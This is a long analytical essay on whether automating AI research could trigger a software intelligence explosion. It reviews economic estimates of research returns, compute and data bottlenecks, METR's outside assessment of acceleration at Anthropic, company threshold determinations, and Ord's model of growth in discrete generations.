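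Eth and Davidson applied this reasoning to AI software in their 2025 report "Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?" They assumed that AI already did all the research and asked whether each doubling of cumulative research effort would more than double software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues cite the report as evidence that software progress would not sustain itself with a fixed research workforce. For an explosion to occur, better software would have to enlarge the workforce.

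Ho and Whitfill made their own estimates of r for three fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which systems learn by trial and error) and language models. They used the number of published papers as a measure of research effort and compared it with estimates of how fast software had improved. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models, about 1.07 to 3.21, is above the threshold, but the intervals for the other two fields start below it, at 0.73 and 0.38.

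These intervals do not account for the possibility that the data measure the wrong things. Modern language models use "residual connections", an idea that came largely from computer vision, but the language-model estimate does not count papers on computer vision as effort. Ho and Whitfill also had no yearly record of software quality, only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume that progress was steady.

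A second estimate for language models is based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency roughly tripled each year. That gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1, whereas the first estimate was above it.

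The known errors may bias estimates of r in either direction. Counting academic research would probably raise r, because academic staff and compute have grown more slowly than those of AI companies. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools. But compute grew quickly throughout the period, so researchers may have credited software with gains that larger training runs made possible. Correcting that error would lower r. Central estimates are so close to 1 that any of these corrections could change whether r is above it.

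### Experiments need compute

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments, using a standard measure called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits research effort, however many AI researchers a company runs.

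The condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, it is enough for r to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research effort must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, no positive β would allow an explosion, because ideas would have to get easier to find as technology advanced. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

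Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to staff, using 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The companies bought much more compute per employee, which gave a σ of 2.58 and suggested that compute and labour are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. In that case, each experiment had become more expensive relative to staff, even though each calculation had become cheaper, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

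The available data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of research compute, so they assumed that it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year. They took that ratio from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a constant number of large experiments, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate from the research group Epoch AI, in which experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

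Ho and Whitfill worked out the intermediate case, in which σ is 1. They used OpenAI's 2024 budget, which included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, to estimate labour's share of research effort at about one-third. Multiplying by that share lowers their central estimates of r from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. For software alone to drive an explosion, r would have to be above 3 before this adjustment.

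A ceiling on research effort can still be very high. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a case, equivalent to a σ of about 0.83, in which unlimited superintelligent AI labour would make software progress about 30 times faster. If labour and compute have equal weight in the formula, the maximum speed-up is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 32-fold at a σ of 0.83, fourfold at 0.67 and only twofold at 0.5. At 30 times today's pace, ten years of progress would take four months, although the acceleration would not be self-sustaining.

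The ceiling might also rise as AI improves. If researchers could reliably predict the results of a full-sized experiment from one a thousandth of the size, the same compute could run a thousand tests instead of one. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage like this does not change the condition for an explosion. But AI systems that kept getting better at designing small experiments would keep increasing the number of useful tests. Developers already extrapolate from very small training runs, and finding out how far AI could extend this would take experiments. Ho and Whitfill propose giving teams of researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and comparing how much progress they make.

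### Gains that depend on scale

Some software improvements are valuable only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this was true of major changes in language models, such as the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which almost all current models use. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed and combined individual innovations to see what each contributed. They found that several improvements together can bring less than the product of their separate effects, and that the measured rate of progress depends on which older algorithm is the baseline.

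Cunningham and colleagues report that the efficiency of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If research effort was tripling every year, r would be about 0.83 for the largest models and 0.37 for small ones.

The difference matters because an explosion driven by software alone has to happen with little new compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 100 and A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. Automated researchers might then invent excellent algorithms that their company lacked the compute to use.

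Developers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs simply because their training runs kept getting larger. If compute stopped growing, companies would have more reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed scale, as academics with small budgets already do. Cunningham and colleagues think a rapid acceleration could still be feasible this way. It is unclear from the historical record how well it would work, because AI companies' compute kept growing throughout the period researchers have studied.

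Data raise a similar problem. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them. Developers have partly overcome this limit in mathematics and programming, where a model can generate many attempts and learn from those a computer confirms are correct.

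This method suits AI research fairly well, because a program can measure whether a change makes training faster. It works less well in biology, where getting an answer may require a laboratory experiment. A shortage of data might therefore hold back general capabilities more than the ability to improve AI.

How to interpret r also depends on how much past AI progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Developers can gain from better filtering of internet text only once. They can more easily keep producing training exercises for models, and AI systems could help write them. But if past efficiency gains came mostly from data that people were paid to create, a million AI researchers might not reproduce those gains. Other researchers argue that most advances have let models learn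 more from the same data, in which case a shortage of data would matter much less.

### Work that AI cannot do

Thorstad's example applies directly to AI research. If 10% of the work can't be sped up, the whole can go at most ten times faster. Doing the other 90% ten times faster makes the whole only 5.3 times faster, and doing it a hundred times faster makes the whole 9.2 times faster.

A weakness of this calculation is that it holds the 10% fixed. If the share of work that needs people shrinks from 10% to 5%, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 times to 20 times, and at 1% it is 100 times. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek argue in a 2026 paper, "When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?", that the speed of automation matters more than how much work is left for people at any given moment. They find that explosive growth is possible in principle if AI takes over the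 remaining tasks quickly enough. Their model includes automated research on hardware as well as software, so it does not show that software alone would be enough.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) considers software alone and separates two kinds of progress that Jones's equation combines. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of compute, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Both have to improve fast enough, because the tasks that still need people limit research progress if only efficiency improves, and a company has to spread the same compute over more and more tasks if only capability does.

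People can move to the tasks that AI cannot do, as Tadepalli's model allows. When AI does 90% of the tasks, each remaining task has ten times as many people. If research needed every task in fixed proportions, the maximum speed-up would be tenfold, as in Thorstad's example. Tadepalli assumes that more work on one task can partly make up for less on another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, which raises the maximum to about 370-fold. The tenfold limit therefore depends on assuming that tasks cannot substitute for one another at all.

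To estimate how fast capability is improving, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it, and finds the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. That length has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli combines this trend with data on how long different tasks take people. He estimates capability returns at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and efficiency returns, which correspond most closely to r, at 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both must be above 1 for an explosion.

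An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which used values drawn from across the range of uncertainty. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. His results suggest that hard-to-automate tasks are a smaller obstacle than the pace of efficiency gains. But the 49% is not an overall probability, because the model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. It also assumes that AI will keep taking over the remaining tasks at a constant proportional rate, though the last few may be much harder than the rest.

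AI may also accelerate some parts of AI development and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose computing requirements add up. If AI improves only one of them, the other eventually accounts for nearly all of the computation, and further improvements to the first hardly matter. They also describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found easy improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human researchers' returns fell much more slowly, so a large number of such agents would not be equivalent to a large number of researchers.

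### The threshold before full automation

Most of these estimates describe a world in which AI does all the research, or soon will. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough now, while people still do part of it. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

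(return to research) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of efficiency growth) > 1

They set the return to research, r measured against total research effort, at 1 (ln 3 / ln 3), because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year and so have staff and compute. For the last quantity they use 6.5, because ECI scores have risen by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute, or 6.5 points with each 2.72-fold increase. They assume that better algorithms raise scores just as more compute does. The condition is then 1 × gain × 6.5 > 1, so each extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

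To estimate the actual gain, they compare two models from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point. Research productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

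Doubling algorithmic efficiency would add about 4.5 ECI points and raise research productivity by nearly 50%. If the return to research is 1, productivity would have to rise by 100% for the acceleration to sustain itself. On these figures, AI already speeds up its own development, but each improvement adds too little to research productivity to produce another improvement of the same size.

The return to research is a shaky input. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast efficiency has grown, and each implies a different threshold if research effort triples every year:

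| Growth in efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all software) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all software) | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But research effort may have grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

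The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and the survey came with the release of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. The engineers' estimates also covered their own work, while research depends on compute as well. If labour accounts for one-third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, making everyone four times as productive raises total effort by only about 60%, or about 3% per ECI point.

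An average could also hide a recent change, because later models have probably helped researchers much more than earlier ones did. Suppose that the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the entire fourfold gain. The threshold for eight points is a gain of about 3.4-fold, so the loop would already have passed it. But technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be below the threshold even if the last eight points had produced all of the gain.

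## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies publish more figures on how much of their research AI does than on how much faster the research goes. AI can do a large share of the work while speeding up the research only a little. Suppose AI writes 80% of a company's code and makes coding ten times as fast. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time on code, the same work now takes them 73% as long, so they get about 37% more done. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, and the compute for experiments stays the same, total research effort rises by about 11%. Progress is then slightly faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating unless the better models speed up the research again.

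The example involves four quantities: AI's share of the work, the speed-up of a single task, the speed-up of overall progress, and any further acceleration that results from this progress. The feedback premise depends on the last, which is also the hardest to measure.

### AI's share of the work

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. When code takes little effort to write, people also write programs they would never have bothered with before. These programs raise AI's share of the code but may add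 little to the research.

In September, Anthropic published an index that comes closer to measuring research itself. The company estimates that the share of its AI R&D that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the ratings are accurate, a 26% share does not necessarily make research much faster. If Claude did 26% of the existing work instantly, people could finish the rest in 74% of the original time, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast.

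OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. An assistant like this saves time, but someone has to follow its work closely enough to notice when it goes wrong. This matters for the feedback premise because a company that has to supervise its AI researchers can't multiply them just by buying chips.

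In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI could do entire research projects. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two cases are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their question. But the test suggests that an AI system can do all the engineering in a project without producing research that specialists accept.

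### The speed of individual tasks

Experiments give better evidence on speed than counts of code do, though the results are now rather old. In early 2025, METR randomly assigned experienced open-source developers to do tasks with or without AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) later repeated the experiment with newer tools. Developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

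Both intervals include zero effect. But METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because developers who rely heavily on AI are less willing to join a study in which they must sometimes work without it. They also hold back the tasks they most want to use AI for. This kind of experiment becomes harder to run as AI improves.

Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's ability to judge their own work. The gains of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, are gains in the value of their work. Their median estimate of the gain in speed was higher, at 3 times. The gain in value is more relevant to research progress, since people can save a lot of time on tasks that matter little. On one version of the question, the workers put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected it to grow more slowly over the following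 year, to 2.5 times in March 2027.

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the company's best internal model in October said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These figures come from informal Slack polls and interviews, and METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People had answered them with little effort, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, and individual gains don't translate directly into gains for a company. METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May 2026 for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions.

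The developers in the 2025 experiment got even the direction of the effect wrong, so the figure of 12 deserves little weight. The doubling between polls may be more informative, because a constant tendency to exaggerate would cancel out. If each better model does help researchers much more than the last, one of the feedback premise's two requirements is met. The other is that the extra help produces enough further progress.

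### The trend in capability

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its capabilities index grew by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, using about ten times as much training compute would raise the score by 15 points. Growth has been fairly steady since, with the best score rising from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

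Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress sped up in 2024 on three of four measures of AI capability. Epoch fitted several kinds of curve to the measures and tested how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to fit it. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI assistance can't explain much of the acceleration, because Claude was still writing only a tiny share of Anthropic's code in 2024. A new training method can therefore speed up progress without AI having done any of the research, so faster progress alone doesn't show that AI is accelerating its own development.

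AI then took over most of the coding at one leading company, and the frontier trend hardly changed. Perhaps the extra labour was too small a part of research effort to affect the trend. Research may also have become harder, so that the trend would have slowed without AI. In that case AI is already important to progress, but only for keeping up the old pace, as ever-larger research teams did for Moore's law. Also, Epoch's index covers only models that outsiders can test, and companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

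### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first detailed outside study of unreleased models and the research behind them. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their conclusions on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held around 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the study.

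The researchers measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes their main result: since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Anthropic therefore made about two years of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year. The estimate changes a good deal with the choice of models and method:

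| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate, with those models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's range under other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

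Part of the acceleration could be a single jump. Mowshowitz accepts that the scores of public models alone are compatible with a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models and little other change in pace. The unreleased models make that reading harder to defend. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fit well. If so, progress sped up, but by less than METR's main estimate.

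METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 may exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The new trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, according to dprkay, so the old one was about 15, the same as Epoch's frontier trend. If the two scales match, Anthropic is now improving almost twice as fast as the public frontier. The difference could come from Anthropic's unreleased models and some catching up with competitors, or from a peculiarity of Anthropic's index.

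According to Infobae, METR itself also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on real work, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also says it is unclear how far the result applies to more complex work. That limitation matters less for AI research than for most other fields, because programs can check much of the work automatically.

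A doubling is still larger than well-informed observers had expected. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Even the 1.4 estimate, which counts all developers, would exceed that.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Its researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration in late 2025 but could not explain why it has lasted. Most of the help came from AI assisting people rather than working alone.

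The public can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to tell how much AI was speeding up the research.

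If METR is right, AI by itself has not quite doubled the pace of progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18. AI would then be making progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

Even this would require a much larger gain for individual researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how large. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. Her argument has four steps:

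1. Capability grows through better software and more training compute. If each used to supply half of the growth and only software has sped up, software progress must triple for the total to double. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to between 2 and 3 because some of the acceleration may have other causes.
2. Software progress takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, a gain in labour alone speeds progress up by only its square root. Researchers must therefore be working 4 to 9 times as fast.
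3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour.
4. After several months at the higher pace, the gain in labour might need to be about tenfold.

Cotra notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report, but both figures are uncertain. If labour is a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the gain in the second step would have to be 8- to 27-fold. If Anthropic's researchers are not ten times as productive, AI may explain less of the acceleration, or the acceleration may be smaller than the index suggests. More compute for experiments could also have contributed, since a company can run more experiments without enlarging its main training runs.

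### What the companies said in November

Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold for this kind of acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that reaching it takes a doubling in the pace of progress, observed or expected, relative to a baseline without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough.

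Anthropic's August risk report said publicly that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that models from mid-July could plausibly have crossed the twofold threshold already. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

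In September, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration. It wrote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, that the model remained well below its human researchers and that its effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. The company's position then changed within about ten days in November:

- **2 November.** Anthropic wrote in its prospectus for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
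- **9 November.** In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it wrote that this model did not meet the threshold, but that the assessment was uncertain.
- **10 November.** It told investors that it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other about the company's future progress. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz disagrees with the judgement on Mythos 5.2. The disagreement is partly about Anthropic's cut-off. An acceleration of 1.97 falls below it and one of 2.03 above it, but nobody can measure the pace that precisely.

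A company selling shares has some reason to advertise rapid progress, though it can also be sued if claims in its prospectus are misleading. Zinner's main concern is that Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. The determination is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic expects but adds little to METR's evidence about what has already happened. Waiting for certainty can delay recognition of an acceleration, because benchmark scores reflect research done months earlier. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

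On 17 November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Astra is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released to outsiders. OpenAI judged that the smaller Sol model did not reach that level. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework defined "High" as help equivalent to giving every researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. That definition concerns how much a model can help with tasks, so a company could have a model with this rating without doubling its pace.

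Independent tests of public models are consistent with these ratings. In their 20 November post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's evaluations that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

### Flat results and rising costs

The technology writer Ramez Naam was unconvinced in his September essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He counts as evidence against an explosion that OpenAI's models had made no clear progress on research tasks taken from the company's own work. This is a better test than the share of code because it uses problems that researchers had to solve. If AI were close to replacing researchers, its scores on those problems should be rising.

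METR's study is the best reply to Naam because it covers internal models that he could not have known about. It also found that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people, which can speed up research even if AI still fails at complete research problems. But if AI remains an assistant, the parts of research that it can't do will increasingly limit the pace, and Naam's flat results would then suggest that the later stages of the loop could slow down.

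The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas raise a different objection, that each unit of AI progress takes more resources than the last. This rising difficulty (β in Jones's equation) does not by itself rule out an explosion.

How fast the cost appears to rise also depends on the unit of progress. If a company bought progress through compute alone, at a constant price per chip, each further 4.5 points on Epoch's index would cost twice as much as the last 4.5, even if research had not become any harder. Garicano and Imas have a stronger argument about money. If the budget has to keep growing to maintain the pace, progress depends on investors and customers, and AI is not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

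METR reported no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, though its researchers had changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times and were not confident. The redactions cover their analysis of those bottlenecks, so economists outside the company can't compare it with their own figures.

### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

METR compared Anthropic's average pace in two periods. The result could reflect either a single jump to a faster, steady pace or a pace that rose all year. Only a pace that kept rising would look like the feedback that the premise describes. Anthropic's compute and staff also kept growing, which self-sustaining acceleration would not require.

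The new figures suggest gains below Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, under which each extra point on Epoch's index must raise research productivity by about 15%. If researchers became ten times as productive within the last year, as Cotra suggests, while Anthropic's models gained 29 points, labour productivity rose by about 8% per point. If labour is only half of research effort, total research productivity rose by about 4% per point. The staff polls imply a similar rise in labour productivity, about 7% per point, if the reported gain doubled from sixfold to 12-fold in four months while the models improved by about ten points.

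All of these figures are well below the 15% threshold, even though they start from unusually generous estimates of how much AI helps. They assume that a point on Anthropic's index equals a point on Epoch's, and the threshold is based on earlier, slower years of progress. With the most favourable estimate of past software progress, the threshold falls to 7%. The gains in labour alone would reach or slightly exceed that, but the gain in total research productivity would still be below it.

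AI can therefore account for most of the acceleration at Anthropic while the feedback loop remains too weak to sustain itself. Researchers could use the third step of Cotra's argument to test whether the loop is getting stronger. If easier ideas are running out faster than before, a doubled pace should fade unless AI helps more each month or the company adds compute and staff more quickly. If the pace stayed doubled for another year or two without faster growth in compute and staff, that would be better evidence of feedback than the doubling itself.

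## How fast the process could run and what would stop it

When an AI system finds a better way to train models, people or another AI system must train a new model with the method, check that it works and put it to use in research before the improvement can help find the next one. The growth equation treats every gain as available immediately, which is why any exponent above 1 gives a finite-time singularity. Ord accounts for the delay and finds that a singularity becomes much harder to produce, though growth can still be extremely fast.

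### Growth in steps

A microphone too close to a loudspeaker howls because the speaker plays each sound back louder and the microphone picks it up again. Ord calculates that if the two are 30 metres apart, each trip round this loop takes about a tenth of a second, so the volume rises in steps. Steps that short are hard to hear, and a smooth curve describes them well enough, but a step in AI research can last for months.

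Ord calls the length of one trip round the loop the generation time. Its effect is easy to see with a growth exponent of 2. Suppose A starts at 1 and its rate of change, per quarter of a year, equals A². The smooth equation gives A = 1/(1 − t), which reaches infinity after exactly one quarter. Now suppose that the gains arrive only at the end of each quarter, so that the next value of A is A + A²:

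1 → 2 → 6 → 42 → 1,806 → 3,263,442

When the smooth curve reaches infinity, the stepped version has only reached 2. The stepped version grows far faster than exponentially, passing three million after 15 months, but it stays finite at every date because it has made only a finite number of finite gains by then. It also stays finite if the steps get shorter, as long as they never get shorter than some minimum.

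A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds within a finite time. Ord proves that, in this stepwise model, there is a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The generation times shrink fast enough for their sum, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ..., to be finite.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up without bound.

Generation times can approach zero without meeting the first condition. If successive generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, ten generations take 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5, and the total grows without limit. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take two years.

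The second condition is much easier to meet. Adding 1 to A in every round is enough, and so is adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on. But gains, however large, can't compensate for rounds that shrink too slowly, because only finitely many rounds would be finished by any given date.

Forecasters usually report doubling times, which depend on both how long a round takes and how much A grows in it. A round that takes one month and doubles A gives the same doubling time as one that takes two months and quadruples it. In the A² example, the doubling time falls towards zero even though every round takes three months. A shrinking doubling time therefore shows that growth is faster than exponential, but not that it leads to a singularity.

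### Doublings with a three-month floor

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published an early model in 1985 in which each round of improvement is shorter than the last. As Ord describes it, AI systems take over the work that keeps Moore's law going, and each doubling of their speed halves the time the next one takes. If the first doubling takes two years, the doubling times form the same series as in Chalmers's extreme case and add up to four years.

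The robotics researcher Hans Moravec found that computers wouldn't have to improve exponentially to reach a singularity. If the second generation of machines is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times, the fourth sixteen times, and so on, the rounds take 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ... of the original time. Together they take about 1.64 times as long as the first round. If the later generations are only two, three, four, ... times as fast as the first, the total time is infinite and there is no singularity.

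Both models let the rounds become as short as the mathematics requires. Chan and colleagues report that large training runs can currently take three months or more. Suppose, then, that no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than three months:

| Doubling | Time without a floor (months) | Finished at month | Time with a floor (months) | Finished at month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
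| 2nd | 12 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| 3rd | 6 | 42 | 6 | 42 |
| 4th | 3 | 45 | 3 | 45 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 46.5 | 3 | 48 |
| 6th | 0.75 | 47.25 | 3 | 51 |
| 7th | 0.375 | about 47.6 | 3 | 54 |

The two versions are identical for almost four years. Without a floor, infinitely many doublings then fit into the next three months. With the floor, speed has risen 32-fold by month 48 and keeps doubling every three months. That is 16-fold growth a year, compared with 1.4-fold at the start of the example. This growth is ordinary exponential growth, but it would multiply speed a thousandfold in only two and a half years.

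Three months is too short a minimum for each cycle of Solomonoff's loop, because the loop requires new chips. Ord estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method for printing the finest circuits, could take decades. Improving a model's main training takes months, while redesigning its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, can take seconds. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

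The floor could also be lower than three months for software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, accept that training a model from scratch takes months but think there may be ways to avoid the delay. Developers might keep improving the same model after its main training run, an option Chan and colleagues also mention, or use more efficient methods to reach a given level of capability with a shorter run. However, a company that uses an efficiency gain to shorten a run can't also use it to make the model more capable. Overlapping several runs would produce models more often, but a run that starts before the previous one has finished can't use that model's discoveries.

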